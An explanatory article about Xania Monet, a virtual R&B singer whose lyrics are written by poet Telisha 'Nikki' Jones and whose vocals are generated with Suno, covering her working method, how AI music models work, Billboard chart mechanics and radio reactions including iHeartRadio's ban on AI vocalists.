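# Xania Monet and her creator, Telisha "Nikki" Jones

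## Who are Xania Monet and Telisha "Nikki" Jones?

Xania Monet is a virtual R&B and gospel singer created in the summer of 2025 by Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Olive Branch, Mississippi. Jones writes the lyrics, and Suno, a commercial AI music generator, turns them into finished recordings, including the singing. In autumn 2025, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" became the first song by a known AI artist to enter a radio chart in Billboard, the American trade magazine whose rankings the music industry uses to measure success. By then Jones already had a record deal with Hallwood Media, a company led by Neil Jacobson, a former executive at the label Interscope. In November 2026, Monet won artist, song and album of the year at the first AI Music Awards in Los Angeles, as Richwine and Ross reported in *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators* (2026).

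Jones is the person who writes the lyrics and signs the contracts. Monet is a character made up of a name, a face in AI-generated pictures, and a voice. The two names are easy to confuse, even for hostile coverage. Stereogum's *Creator Of Billboard-Charting AI Artist Xania Monet Reveals Herself* uses the name "Xania Jones" at one point.

### The poet

Jones was 31 when the project made the news in September 2025. Much of what the public knows about her earlier life comes from Billboard's reporting. People of Color in Tech's *This New R&B Star Just Inked A $3M Deal* (2025) summarizes that reporting, saying that she owned a design studio, grew up singing in church, and writes all her own lyrics. According to AfroTech, she had been writing poems since she was 24, so she had about seven years of them to draw on when she started using Suno. She writes about her own life and the lives of friends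 and relatives.

Jones grew up going to church, but Songfacts' *Xania Monet* says she lacked the vocal talent to sing the songs herself. Gayle King, co-host of *CBS Mornings*, told Jones on air that she can't sing. In Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026), Kristin Robinson, who covers AI for Billboard, said that Jones thinks of herself as a poet and didn't really know how to turn a poem into a finished song.

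Outlets describe Jones's occupation differently. Taylor (2025), in an early report for Face2Face Africa, calls her a poet and designer. Simpson calls her a "poet and programmer" in *Xania is an extension of me*, though "programmer" is probably generous, because he also explains that she made Monet while teaching herself AI. Some coverage spells her first name Talisha or Tulisha.

### The character

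The day after Jones's first television interview in November 2025, Stereogum wrote that Monet had been created four months earlier. That points to July, the same month the first Monet tracks came out, so Jones began releasing songs more or less as soon as she created Monet.

Apple Music describes Monet as a contemporary R&B vocalist with a "church-bred, down-to-earth" delivery, in the vein of Keyshia Cole, K. Michelle and Muni Long, three American singers who also sing plainly about heartbreak. Like Jones, the character is a Black woman. Her songs are mostly slow ballads with some piano and backing vocals. Apple Music's page for her first album, *Unfolded*, presents it as something like a therapy session, with old slights and recent disappointments told in detail. Some of the titles read like lines from a diary, such as "I tried to be her". In "How Was I Supposed to Know?" the narrator asks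 how she could have set a standard for men when her father never showed her one.

The songs are in the first person, and Jones says the words are entirely her own. When King objected that fans who write to Monet believe she is real, Jones answered that Monet is "an extension of me" and that she therefore looks at her as a real person. "Extension" is a fair description of the lyrics but a less accurate one of the voice, which Jones did not sing and by most accounts could not have sung.

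Jones's manager, Romel Murphy, has given a reason for creating a character instead of publishing the songs under Jones's name. He told CNN, in remarks that Stereogum quotes, that society expects singers to have a certain kind of voice and a certain look, and that the avatar was a way to let people connect with the words. This explains the voice better than the face, because a poet who can't sing needs someone or something to sing for her but can still put her own photograph on the cover.

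### What an AI artist is

An AI music generator is a program that produces a complete recording from typed text. The user describes the sound in a prompt, such as "slow tempo" or "female voice", and can paste in lyrics to be set to music. Moments later, the program returns an audio file with singing and accompaniment. If the user doesn't like the result, she can ask for another. On Science Friday, Robinson named Suno and its rival Udio as the main companies in the business, though Udio was by then turning toward tools for remixing existing songs. Suno dominated the market, producing seven million songs a day according to an investor presentation that Robinson obtained in November 2025.

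That is different from playing an instrument, even an electronic one. Laurie Spiegel, a composer who has written music software since the 1970s, explained on the same program that a player shapes the sound from moment to moment and hears it change, while someone using a generator gives an instruction and waits. She compared this to writing notes on staff paper and getting back a performance that isn't quite what you had in mind, and she thought prompt writing might be at the first stage of becoming an art form. Jones calls AI both a tool and an instrument, but on Spiegel's account "tool" fits better.

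An AI artist is a performing name whose singing voice comes from software of this kind, usually along with the music and pictures. The voice is what matters in this definition. Professional songwriters and producers have told Robinson, mostly off the record, that they now use Suno in their writing sessions, but nobody would call a human singer who records the result an AI artist. Some cases are mixed. The R&B singer Eric Bellinger runs an AI project called Aries Ivory and sings alongside it as himself. Their joint song won a prize for human and AI hybrids at the same awards that honored Monet, as Lawrence reported in *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards* (2026). Monet's songs are closer to fully AI-generated, since the words are the only human contribution that a listener hears directly.

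Invented performers are much older than this technology, and Robinson expects people who make AI characters to say so. Her example was Gorillaz, Damon Albarn's band, whose members are presented as cartoon characters. Like Monet, they are invented faces for a real writer's work. Listeners know this, and the fiction lets Albarn try styles they might not expect of him. But people, including Albarn, sang and played on the Gorillaz records, whereas a Monet song would be only a poem without Suno. The musicians on those records can also perform the songs live. Murphy told Billboard in September 2025 that he and Jones were preparing Monet's first live performance, but they had no singer to put on stage.

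Other AI acts found an audience before Monet. Robinson describes how, in 2025, "A Million Colors", an AI song under the name Vinih Pray, climbed TikTok's viral chart in June, and The Velvet Sundown, a supposed band with AI music and pictures, caught on later that summer. She still regards Monet as the turning point because a traditional music company signed the project and the songs were starting to climb Billboard's gospel charts.

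### Releases and main events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Jones puts out a dozen separate tracks under Monet's name |
| 8 August 2025 | *Unfolded*, the first album: 24 songs, including "How Was I Supposed to Know?" and "Let Go, Let God" |
| 3 September 2025 | *Pieces Left Behind*, a seven-track EP; the single "Daddy" also comes out in September |
| Mid-September 2025 | Billboard reports the deal with Hallwood Media; other outlets pick up the story and name Jones |
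| 1 November 2025 | Date of the Billboard chart on which "How Was I Supposed to Know?" enters Adult R&B Airplay, which ranks songs by plays on stations that serve adult R&B listeners |
| 5 November 2025 | Jones appears on *CBS Mornings*; the song's official video goes online the same day |
| 9 January 2026 | *The Things I Didn't Say*, the second album: 21 songs |
| 12–13 November 2026 | Monet wins four prizes at the AI Music Awards and the conference before it |

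That comes to about 65 tracks in roughly six months. Most singers who write their own material would need years to record that many, but Jones had a stock of poems and could make each new recording with little effort using a generator, so the count is weak evidence of how much care went into any one song.

The second album consists entirely of ballads, according to Kellman, who wrote Monet's biography for Apple Music. Jones said in September 2025 that she planned to work with human producers on her next project. It is unclear whether any worked on the January album.

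Monet's releases seem to stop there. Apple Music lists *The Things I Didn't Say* as her latest, and Kellman's biography ends with it. If Jones has put out more since, it has drawn little attention. The song and the album that won in November 2026 both date from August 2025, the second month of Monet's existence.

### How Jones came forward

At first, listeners knew only the character. According to Songfacts, so did record companies. Executives who wanted to sign Monet asked to meet her on Zoom, and Jones told them the singer wasn't camera-ready. Monet wouldn't sing for them either, and they grew suspicious.

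The account on Songfacts, a music-trivia site, needs some care because it says that everybody was fooled and then skips about two months to Jones revealing herself on television. People of Color in Tech, following Billboard, describes a Zoom pitch to several label executives before the deal, and adds that one major label made an offer despite the record industry's lawsuit against Suno. A label that weighed the lawsuit must have known how the songs were made. Most likely both accounts are true of different moments: the companies came looking for a singer, learned that Jones was a poet using software, and some of them kept bidding.

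The press had Jones's name by mid-September 2025. On 18 September, Taylor, drawing on Billboard, identified Monet's creator as a Mississippi poet who had used Suno to turn her poetry into songs. Five days later, People of Color in Tech gave her age, hometown and studio. Jones herself stayed out of public view, and Murphy spoke to the press. When Monet reached the radio chart, France's CNN report, *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut on a Billboard*, quoted Murphy at length and took its description of Jones from the Apple Music biography.

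Jones first showed herself in the interview with King on *CBS Mornings*. Simpson dates the broadcast to Thursday 6 November, but CBS (2025) gives Wednesday 5 November. Jones took King through the steps of making a track in Suno and answered questions about whether working this way was a shortcut. In a clip that KQED later played, she said she was there because she wanted people to know "there was a real person behind Xania".

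The day after the broadcast, her publicists put out a release presenting it as a reveal. The release, which ran as antiMusic's *Xania Monet Reveals Her True Identity As Telisha Nikki Jones* (2025), promised readers "the mind behind the machine". Jones's identity had already been public for seven weeks, but the broadcast added her face and speaking voice. That had some value for a project that had drawn suspicion by never appearing on camera.

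Unlike Jones, the creators of many AI acts have never identified themselves. Billboard observed in autumn 2025 that many of the AI acts on its charts had "anonymous or mysterious origins", and a year later some still did. At the AI Music Awards, Jones accepted Monet's song of the year award in person. The rapper Slime Dot won both hip-hop prizes, but the avatar accepted them in a recorded video because the person who makes the songs had still not come forward.

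## How does Jones turn a poem into a finished song?

Much of what is publicly known about Jones's method comes from a brief demonstration she gave Gayle King on *CBS Mornings*. She writes a lyric, pastes it into Suno, describes how the song should sound, and listens to the result. If she doesn't like it, she either changes something and tries again or reruns it with the same inputs.

### What she showed on television

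According to AfroTech, which gives the fullest account of the prompts, Jones chose "female voice", "soulful vocals", "slow tempo", "R&B style", "light guitar" and "heavy drums". None of them specifies the tune, key or chords. Suno returned several versions, which she reviewed and adjusted until she had a final one.

Stereogum describes the same routine less politely, saying that she copies and pastes a poem and sometimes has to "hit refresh a bunch of times" before she gets something she likes. A refresh repeats the same request, but Jones seems to change her requests too. In KQED's *AI-Generated Music Is Here. How Are Artists Adapting?*, Nastia Voynovskaya says that Jones gets a batch of options and can then type further prompts to tweak them.

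How long this takes is harder to establish. At the AI Music Awards a year later, presenters and winners told Richwine and Ross about hours of prompting to get the right sound, but they were speaking for a whole field and wanted it to be respected. The Urban News's *Xania Monet* reports that Jones spent months refining lyrics, trying out AI vocals and working on the character's image. But Jones began releasing songs almost as soon as she had created Monet, which left little time for months of work on the sound before the first release. "Months" makes more sense if it includes writing the poems or work done after the first songs were out.

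Jones didn't begin with a singer in mind. According to Songfacts, she kept trying prompts until she got a powerful female R&B voice. She then had to keep that voice consistent across some 65 tracks, which takes some care because prompting for a "female voice" can produce a different woman each time. Suno's Personas feature, available since 2024, saves the vocal character of one track for use in others. Jones may have used it, or she may have chosen the versions that sounded to her like the same person.

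### The song about a father

In the lines of "How Was I Supposed to Know?" that KQED broadcast, the narrator says her mother did her best but couldn't teach her what it feels like when a father speaks. Later she admits that she mistook settling for a sign of love. Jones told King that the song came from her father's death, when she was eight.

The broadcast lines never mention a death. The father in them "never showed me what felt right", which could describe a father who died, one who left, or one who stayed but kept quiet. That ambiguity probably helped the song attract listeners, and it was in the poem before any software was involved.

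When Jones pastes a lyric into Suno, she has already settled the story, title, rhymes and order of the lines. Her line lengths also set some of the rhythm, because a crowded line has to be sung faster and a short one leaves room to stretch a word. A poem has no chorus, so turning one into a song means deciding which lines to repeat. Suno users can mark the sections by putting a label such as "verse" or "chorus" above a block of text. Without labels, the software generates a structure automatically.

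The prompts narrow the music down a little further but leave nearly all of it open. AfroTech doesn't tie the six phrases to one song, but they fit this one well enough, a slow R&B ballad sung by a woman. "Slow tempo" rules out a dance track but allows dozens of speeds. Suno fills in the rest at once, including which note the title falls on, which chords go under it, where the singer takes a breath, and whether she sounds angry or just tired.

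Jones then listens to what Suno has generated. Two versions of the same lyric can have different tunes, so she is choosing between different pieces of music, unlike a producer choosing between a singer's takes of the same melody. This is where she has the most influence over the melody. She can reject as many tunes as she likes, but Suno has to generate any replacement.

### How software sings a lyric

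Suno publishes little about how its models work, so the account below is based on several open research models that do the same job and that their developers have described in detail. The claim that Suno works in roughly the same way is an inference.

A digital recording is a long list of numbers that trace the movement of a loudspeaker. At CD quality, there are 44,100 numbers a second for each of two stereo channels, or about 21 million in a four-minute song. A network can't practically write them one at a time, so these systems first compress the sound. An encoder network turns each short slice of sound into a compact code, and a decoder network turns the code back into sound. Engineers train the two together on real recordings until the decoded sound is close to the original.

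In YuE, a model that researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and their partners released in January 2025, the code consists of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of sounds. YuE divides each second of a song into fifty slices, so a four-minute song has 12,000. Much as a chatbot generates words, a large network takes in the style description and lyrics and predicts one slice at a time, basing each on the ones before it. For each slice, it gives every token a probability, and the program draws one at random, favoring the likelier ones. The network learned these probabilities by repeatedly predicting the next slice of real songs and being adjusted to better match the recordings.

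To handle singing, YuE predicts separate tokens for the voice and the accompaniment, because loud instruments tend to blur the words when one token represents both. It also places the lyrics of each verse or chorus just before the sound of that section. Otherwise the singing tends to drift from the text as the song goes on. A second, smaller network then adds finer detail, and the decoder produces the audio.

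DiffRhythm, which a team led from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China published in March 2025, builds the whole song at once instead of from left to right. It uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. In training, the researchers add random noise to the compressed code of real songs, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new song, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in a series of steps, each guided by the lyrics and style. It can make a song of four and three-quarter minutes in about ten seconds. ACE-Step 1.5, an open model from early 2026, combines the two approaches. A language model drafts a plan that includes details such as tempo and key, and a diffusion network turns the plan into sound.

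Style words work because the training data pairs recordings with descriptions. After enough examples, "soulful vocals" makes the network favor the kinds of singing that people describe that way. (Several lawsuits against Suno concern whether AI companies may train on other people's recordings.) Many systems amplify the effect with a technique called guidance. The program makes each prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without, and multiplies the difference. If "heavy drums" makes a drum hit slightly more likely at a given moment, guidance makes it much more likely.

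The refresh button can give Jones a different song from the same poem and the same six phrases because the random draws, or the starting noise, differ each time. In a model like YuE, the differences also build up, because everything after the first line has to fit that line's tune.

These systems can all generate a song without writing a score. The melody exists only as sound unless someone transcribes it.

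The best public clue to Suno's method is Bark, a speech program that the company open-sourced in April 2023. Bark generates audio from text by predicting audio tokens one after another, and users could get it to attempt singing by putting musical note symbols around a line. Suno has replaced its music models several times since then, so they may no longer closely resemble Bark.

### Which Suno?

Suno released version 4.5 in May 2025 and version 5 that September. *Unfolded* came out on 8 August, so "How Was I Supposed to Know?" must have been made with the 4.5 generation or an older version. Jones could have used version 5 for the January 2026 album.

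Version 5 arrived with Suno Studio, a browser-based editing program that was at first open only to subscribers on the top plan. In Studio, a user can generate separate parts, such as the drums or the vocal, and arrange them on a timeline. This gives far more control than typing "heavy drums" in a prompt, but Studio came out too late for Jones to use it on Monet's best-known song. Version 5.5, released in March 2026, let paying users put their own singing voice on generated tracks. It also let them train a personal version of the model on at least six of their own songs, and Jones had about 60.

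The bigger change came on 9 September 2026 with version 6. Users can now ask in ordinary language for a change to one section or one lyric and keep the rest of the song. Someone who works as Jones does can therefore fix a bad second verse without risking a good first one. Version 6 also accepts a mixture of text, audio, images and video as a starting point.

Suno retired all its earlier models on the same day, including the one that generated "How Was I Supposed to Know?", two months before it won song of the year in November 2026. Suno said it trained the new models from scratch on different data, some of it licensed from music companies, but Universal and Sony dispute in court that this amounts to a fresh start. If Jones pasted in the same poem today with the same prompts, a different model would generate the vocals, probably in a different voice.

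Suno also began limiting downloads that September to discourage people from flooding the streaming services. The limit was 20 songs a month on its Pro plan and 60 on its Premier plan, with an exemption for Premier users who export from Studio. The 24 songs of *Unfolded* would have exceeded a month's allowance on the Pro plan.

Much of Jones's work in Suno is picking the better version of a song. When Suno launched version 6, it said the models had learned partly from users' preferences, such as which of two versions of a song a user liked better.

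### Who decides what

| Part of the song | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Words, story and title | Jones |
| Order of verses and choruses | Jones, if she marks it in the lyric; otherwise Suno |
| Genre, rough speed and main instruments | Jones, in a few words |
| Melody | Suno; Jones can reject it |
| Harmony (the chords) | Suno; Jones can reject it |
| Arrangement (what each instrument plays, and when) | Suno, within Jones's prompts |
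| Voice | Suno, after Jones asks for a soulful woman |
| Performance (phrasing, breaths, emphasis) | Suno; Jones can reject it |
| Which version to release | Jones |

Two legal articles divide the work in similar ways. In *Xania Monet Monet Monet*, Ranade (2025) attributes the lyrics and prompts to the human and the melody, harmony and vocal performance to the AI. *AI Artists in the Music Industry*, from a New York University law journal, credits Jones with the lyrics and Suno with the vocals and instrumentals.

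The exception is *Xania Monet* (Alvarado, 2025), an Orange County Register article that says Jones writes "the lyrics and basic compositions herself" and leaves only the vocals to AI. If that were right, the table would be wrong about the melody and perhaps the chords. This is possible, since Suno lets users upload audio and someone with no training can hum a tune into a phone. But the accounts of the CBS demonstration describe pasting and prompting, and mention no humming or keyboard. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Robinson's remark on Science Friday that Jones didn't really know how to finish a song. Jones told Richwine and Ross only that she wrote all the lyrics and then set them to music with the help of AI. "Basic compositions" is most likely a loose phrase, perhaps for the verses and choruses of the lyric.

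According to People of Color in Tech (2025), Jones claims all the songwriting and production credits. Her claim is about who owns the songs, and it doesn't show that she composed the melodies. Readers could assume she did, because a songwriting credit in the music business normally covers the tune as well as the words.

Jones gives selection more weight than it has in the table. In a 2026 talk at a technology summit in Miami, she argued that as technical barriers fall, success depends on taste, vision and creative decisions that machines can't make on their own, according to the organizer's summary, Sand's *Creativity & AI* (2026). She also argued that AI is most valuable when it makes creative work harder, which seems odd given that she released a 24-song album within weeks of her first track. She may mean that it is harder to stand out once anyone can make a clean recording, which must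 be true on a service that produces millions of songs a day.

Taste matters here. Someone with a bad ear, given the same poems and software, would have released worse songs. But it is difficult to say how much taste matters, because the accounts of the demonstration don't include how many versions Jones throws away. If she keeps one in fifty, she is doing something close to a producer's job, but if she keeps one in three, the software deserves most of the credit for the sound.

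Jones's and Suno's contributions are easiest to confuse in the performance, because a listener hears them together. The grief in the words of "How Was I Supposed to Know?" is Jones's, while the catch in the voice comes from software that has learned how people sing sad songs. In BET's *Gayle King Clocks AI Artist Creator's Tea*, Jones says that technology amplifies emotion rather than erasing it.

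### Are all the words hers?

Jones has consistently said that she writes the lyrics herself. "Lyrics are a hundred percent me, real-life experience", she told King, as quoted by Sithathu in *Telisha 'Nikki' Jones defends AI artist Xania Monet amid industry backlash*. Voynovskaya adds that Jones says she writes without any help from AI.

The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media* reports a lower number from Murphy, who said that around 90 percent of her lyrics draw on personal experiences. According to Taylor, Murphy told Billboard that friends and community inspired the other 10 percent. He was talking about where the stories come from, while Jones was mainly talking about who wrote them down, so his number doesn't mean that Suno or a chatbot wrote the rest.

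They hardly disagree even about the stories. The San Antonio Observer's *Xania Monet Creator Telisha "Nikki" Jones Defends Viral AI Singer* quotes Jones including "a close family member, or a close friend" among her subjects. So "a hundred percent me" is a little too strong as a description of the subject matter, though nobody would hold that against an ordinary songwriter.

The evidence that Jones wrote every line is still mostly her own word and her manager's. Suno and any chatbot will write lyrics on request, and no one can tell from the recordings whether she ever asked for them, though dated drafts of her poems could show this. Her account is plausible because she was a poet well before she tried Suno, and people usually turn to AI for the part they can't do, which in her case was the music. But she also has a strong reason to say she wrote the lyrics, since her standing as an artist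 depends on them.

### Pictures, video and other people

The San Antonio Observer says that Jones uses AI for Monet's visuals as well as her vocals and songs. Coverage regularly names Suno as the source of the sound but explains much less about how Jones makes the images. She owns a printing company, Nikki's Designs & Prints, so making images is closer to her trade than making music. She may not have created the avatar alone. Murphy told CNN that "we" wanted to create it, which suggests that he had some part in the decision.

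The official video for "How Was I Supposed to Know?" is a partial exception to the AI imagery because it uses live-action footage. It came out three months after the song, so it did not contribute to the song's sound or its first weeks of success.

It is less clear whether other musicians have worked on the recordings. Radio Facts' *AI Artist Xania Monet Lands $3M Record Deal* says that Jones "polished a few with live instruments", without naming the songs or the players, and also that she never set foot in a studio. Both could be true, since instruments can be recorded at home, but the claim about instruments needs better support. In September 2025 Murphy described work with human producers as something for upcoming projects, which would be odd if musicians were already playing on the records. The day after the CBS interview, the singer Baby Tate asked in an angry video why Jones couldn't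 at least have got somebody to make the beat. She had no inside knowledge, but evidently nothing in the interview had suggested to her that somebody had made it.

The San Antonio Observer describes the singing voice as entirely computer-generated, and the accounts of Jones's method don't mention a human vocalist. A human producer who rewrote a chorus or replayed the drums would be the first person to make any of the music on a Monet record by hand, unless Radio Facts is right about the live instruments.

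## How did the song reach a Billboard radio chart, and what does No. 30 mean?

"How Was I Supposed to Know?" entered Adult R&B Airplay at No. 30 on the chart dated 1 November 2025. The chart has only 30 places, and the song never rose higher. Six weeks earlier it had been No. 1 on a different Billboard chart, but No. 30 on the radio chart was probably harder to reach, because the two charts measure different things.

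### How Billboard counts

Luminate, a data company, collects the numbers from streaming services, retailers and other suppliers. Each chart covers a week from Friday to Thursday and is dated nine days after that week ends. For example, "Let Me" by Victoria Monét, a human singer with a similar name, topped the Adult R&B Airplay chart dated 20 June 2026 with plays from 5 to 11 June, according to RTTNews' *Victoria Monet's 'Let Me' Reaches No. 1*. Counting back from a chart's date therefore shows which week's events lay behind each of Xania Monet's positions.

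Billboard's digital sales charts are the simplest, ranking songs by paid downloads. Because most people now stream music instead of buying it, about a thousand sales can be enough to appear on Country Digital Song Sales, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). VICE reports that in August 2025 an AI act called ChildPets Galore reached No. 14 on Christian Digital Song Sales with 1,000 downloads. At $1.29 each, a common price, that is $1,290 in US sales.

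Other charts, such as Gospel Streaming Songs, count only streams. The best-known song charts mix everything together. These include the Hot 100, which covers all genres, and genre charts such as Hot R&B Songs. To add up streams, sales and radio listening, Luminate converts each into the equivalent of one sale. Luminate's *Equivalent weighting* gives the rates that applied until the end of 2025:

*Song units = sales + (paid streams ÷ 125) + (ad-supported streams ÷ 375) + (programmed streams ÷ 500) + (radio audience ÷ 800)*

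In programmed streams, the service picks the song, as an internet radio station does. Some of the "Hot" charts use slightly different weights but work the same way. Suppose that in one week a song has 1,000 downloads, 250,000 paid streams, 150,000 ad-supported streams and a radio audience of 80,000. It gets 1,000 + 2,000 + 400 + 100 = 3,500 units. The downloads supply more than a quarter of the total, so a small group of fans who buy a song can raise its position on a mixed chart considerably.

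Airplay charts exclude sales and streams. Billboard and Luminate keep a list of stations, called a panel, for each radio format, and Luminate's *Format panels* names the Adult R&B panel as the source for this chart. The panel has had about 65 stations, which play current and older R&B to adults. Luminate gets its airplay data from Mediabase, a service that monitors radio stations, according to Luminate's *Methodology 101*.

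Billboard ranks songs on Adult R&B Airplay by how many times the panel's stations played them that week. Audience size doesn't matter, so a play at 3 a.m. in a small city counts as much as one at breakfast time in Chicago. Downloads and streams don't count, so listeners can affect the chart only by persuading stations to play a song. Program directors decide what each station plays. They pay attention to what listeners like, but No. 30 is mainly evidence that some of them were willing to try the song.

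### Monet's chart positions

Monet first charted in September 2025, about two months after Jones began releasing songs. The table lists the main positions in order. The Emerging Artists chart ranks newer acts, rather than songs, by their combined sales, streams and airplay.

| Chart date | Song or act | Chart | What it counts | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Xania Monet | Emerging Artists | Mixed | 25 (debut) |
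| September 2025 | "Let Go, Let God" | Hot Gospel Songs | Mixed | 21 (debut) |
| 20 September 2025 | "How Was I Supposed to Know?" | R&B Digital Song Sales | Downloads | 1 |
| 20 September 2025 | "How Was I Supposed to Know?" | Digital Song Sales, all genres | Downloads | 22 |
| 27 September 2025 | "How Was I Supposed to Know?" | Hot R&B Songs | Mixed | 20 (peak) |
| 27 September 2025 | "Let Go, Let God" | Gospel Digital Song Sales | Downloads | 3 (peak) |
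| 25 October 2025 | "Let Go, Let God" | Hot Gospel Songs | Mixed | 3 (peak) |
| 25 October 2025 | "Let Go, Let God" | Gospel Streaming Songs | Streams | 10 (peak) |
| 1 November 2025 | "How Was I Supposed to Know?" | Adult R&B Airplay | Radio plays | 30 (debut and peak) |
| 6 December 2025 | "If Only You Knew" | Hot Gospel Songs | Mixed | 14 (peak) |

The song's No. 1 on the R&B sales chart is less impressive than it looks, because the chart covers a small market and the song probably needed only a modest number of buyers to top it. In the same week, it ranked No. 22 among downloads of all genres, so 21 songs from outside R&B outsold the country's best-selling R&B download.

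Hot R&B Songs is a better test because it includes streaming. The song reached No. 20 of 25 there, on figures for 12 to 18 September. Billboard broke the news of the Hallwood deal on 16 September, and some people must have played the song out of curiosity. The news can't explain the No. 1 in sales, which was based on the previous week, ending 11 September.

"Let Go, Let God" did better against its competition, reaching No. 3 on a chart that combines streams, downloads and airplay, although the field in gospel is much smaller than in pop. It was only tenth on the gospel streaming chart that week, so downloads, and perhaps some airplay, must have lifted it past songs that people streamed more.

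None of Monet's songs entered the Hot 100. The radio executive Phil Becker wrongly claimed in a column for Barrett Media, a trade site for broadcasters, that she "just cracked" it. The No. 22 he also cites comes from the all-genre sales chart.

### How the song got on the radio

The song first caught on through TikTok, before the No. 1 sales ranking and the record deal, according to AllHipHop's *AI Artist Xania Monet Makes Billboard History*. Radio play came last, which is common for new music now because program directors can see what is already popular online before risking airtime on it.

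But stations don't usually find such songs entirely on their own. Record companies employ promoters who send new singles to program directors and press them to add the songs to their playlists. Synnistry's *The Human Touch Behind AI Artist Xania Monet's Success* describes Hallwood doing this with adult R&B stations across the country. According to Luminate data cited in the blog, Monet's songs got just two plays in the early weeks and later got hundreds a week. By mid-October they had reached more than a million radio listeners.

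Radio audience figures usually count impressions, so someone who hears a song five times adds five to the total, and a million impressions can come from fewer than a million people. At the 2025 rates, a million impressions counted as much as 1,250 downloads on a mixed chart.

Synnistry also argues that airplay helped sustain the project and steady Monet's audience after her streams fell 24 percent in the week following their peak. The timing fits, but publicity around the deal was arriving at the same time, so the effect of radio is hard to separate. The claim that Monet was the only charting AI act to keep any momentum was also premature, because others had barely started.

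Murphy told AllHipHop that radio would be part of the promotion strategy for any traditional artist. He credited the song's success to how it resonated with listeners and hoped it would reach No. 1. By the time of that report, the song was already on the chart and the team was seeking a full radio campaign, so the promotion that got it to No. 30 may have been fairly small.

Plays rose 28 percent in the deciding week, 17 to 23 October. According to AllHipHop, the song was played by 15 reporting stations, which are those whose plays count toward the ranking. *AI Artist Makes Billboard Radio Chart Debut* (Ducrocq, 2025) specifies that they were adult R&B stations. Becker's column gives about 25, but may have included non-reporting stations or ones that added the song later. The figure of 15 is the better one for the chart, and probably comes from Trevor Anderson's 31 October Billboard article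 announcing the entry.

If the panel had about 65 stations that week, airplay on fewer than a quarter of them was enough to get the song onto the chart. The song also got few plays. Synnistry reports only that there were hundreds, but 300 a week across 15 stations, for example, would be about three a day at each. Someone who listened to one of those stations all day would probably have noticed the song, but in most American cities no adult R&B station played it.

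Another count suggests that Monet was far from being a radio star. *AI Artist Xania Monet Racks Up 82 Hours of Global Radio Airplay* (Harris, 2025) reported in mid-November that SeatPick, a ticketing platform, had found 1,283 plays of her ten most popular songs worldwide over three months, 887 of them in the United States. The leading cities were Tallahassee (103), Kansas City (82) and Oklahoma City (70). None of these is among the country's biggest radio markets, but that matters less on a chart that ignores audience size.

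Over the same period, SeatPick counted 116,616 plays for Kehlani, the R&B singer who had criticized Monet's record deal. That is about 91 times Monet's total. Even FKA twigs, whose music is much less suited to daytime radio, had five times as many plays as Monet.

SeatPick's chief executive said the true figures were probably higher because tracking platforms aren't very accurate, and 887 American plays looks low beside Luminate's hundreds a week. Harris writes that a Monet song plays somewhere in the world every nine minutes and 44 seconds. This can only be true of the last day SeatPick measured, when there were almost 150 plays. The average across the three months was closer to one every hour and 45 minutes. Stations were therefore playing Monet far more in mid-November than in August or September.

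### What was Monet the first to do?

France quotes Billboard as calling Monet "the first known AI artist" to get enough plays to enter one of its radio charts. People who shorten the claim often leave out the radio part and say she was the first AI artist on any Billboard chart, which she wasn't.

ChildPets Galore charted earlier. Its song "The Only Thing I Can Take to Heaven", credited to the songwriter Cindy Hugo, appeared on a chart dated 16 August 2025, so the thousand people who bought it did so by 7 August, the day before *Unfolded* came out.

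By the time Monet reached the radio chart, Billboard had counted at least six AI or AI-assisted acts on its various charts within a few months. VICE lists them. Besides Monet and ChildPets Galore, they were:

- Unbound Music, a project by the songwriter Terrance LeDoux, at No. 47 on Emerging Artists and No. 10 on Rock Digital Song Sales with "You Got This"
- Enlly Blue, by Thong Viet, at No. 44 on Emerging Artists and No. 15 on Rock Digital Song Sales with "Through My Soul"
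- Juno Sky, a contemporary Christian act by Nguyen Duc Nam, at No. 44 on Emerging Artists a week later
- Breaking Rust, a country act, at No. 9 on Emerging Artists, with "Livin' on Borrowed Time" at No. 5 on Country Digital Song Sales

Most of the song positions on this list come from sales charts, where a thousand downloads can be enough to place a song. Breaking Rust's other song, "Walk My Walk", entered the country sales chart at No. 14 and later reached No. 1. Soon afterward, the gospel act Solomon Ray topped Billboard's gospel sales chart, which Monet never did. Monet's radio entry stands out because stations had to choose to play her song.

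Billboard's claim also covers only "known" AI acts. It checked its list by running songs through a detection tool from the streaming service Deezer, and some of the acts also disclosed their use of AI. Billboard conceded that the real number could be higher because it had become hard to tell whether a song used AI and how much. An earlier song with a generated voice could have reached a radio chart under a human-sounding name, though there is no particular reason to think one did. Monet holds the record partly because Jones has been open about using Suno.

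### Did iHeartRadio drop her?

At the AI Music Awards in November 2026, Murphy told the audience that iHeartRadio had pulled Monet from its stations because she is AI. Lawrence, who reported the remark, quotes him asking whether the company was going to "gate-keep what fans and what people are listening to". iHeartMedia, which runs iHeartRadio, owns more US radio stations than anyone else, so losing its airplay would be a serious setback for any song.

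It would also mean that the company changed its mind. Becker's column credits Monet's chart entry partly to programmers at iHeart, along with those at four other radio groups (Audacy, Saga, Summit and Connoisseur). He doesn't say how many of the 15 stations belonged to each group, but if even three or four were iHeart's, the song could have lost its place on the chart without them.

iHeart's public policy supports Murphy's account. On 24 November 2025, its stations began calling themselves "Guaranteed Human" in their hourly announcements. A staff memo by the programming chief Tom Poleman, which Venta (2025), in *iHeart Launches Anti-AI "Guaranteed Human" Campaign*, printed in full, says: "We don't play AI music that features synthetic vocalists pretending to be human." Radio Ink's *iHeartMedia Draws Industry Line Against AI Voices With New Policy* calls iHeart the first major American radio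 group to write such a rule. Staff could still use AI for work that listeners don't hear, such as scheduling and research.

Urban Mag's *iHeartRadio Bans AI-Generated Music and Voices Under "Guaranteed Human" Policy* predicted at the time that the ban would immediately affect Monet and TaTa, an AI artist created by the producer Timbaland. A statement a year later from Murphy, Monet's manager, is more direct evidence that it did. Murphy had a complaint to make, but he was describing what iHeart had promised to do.

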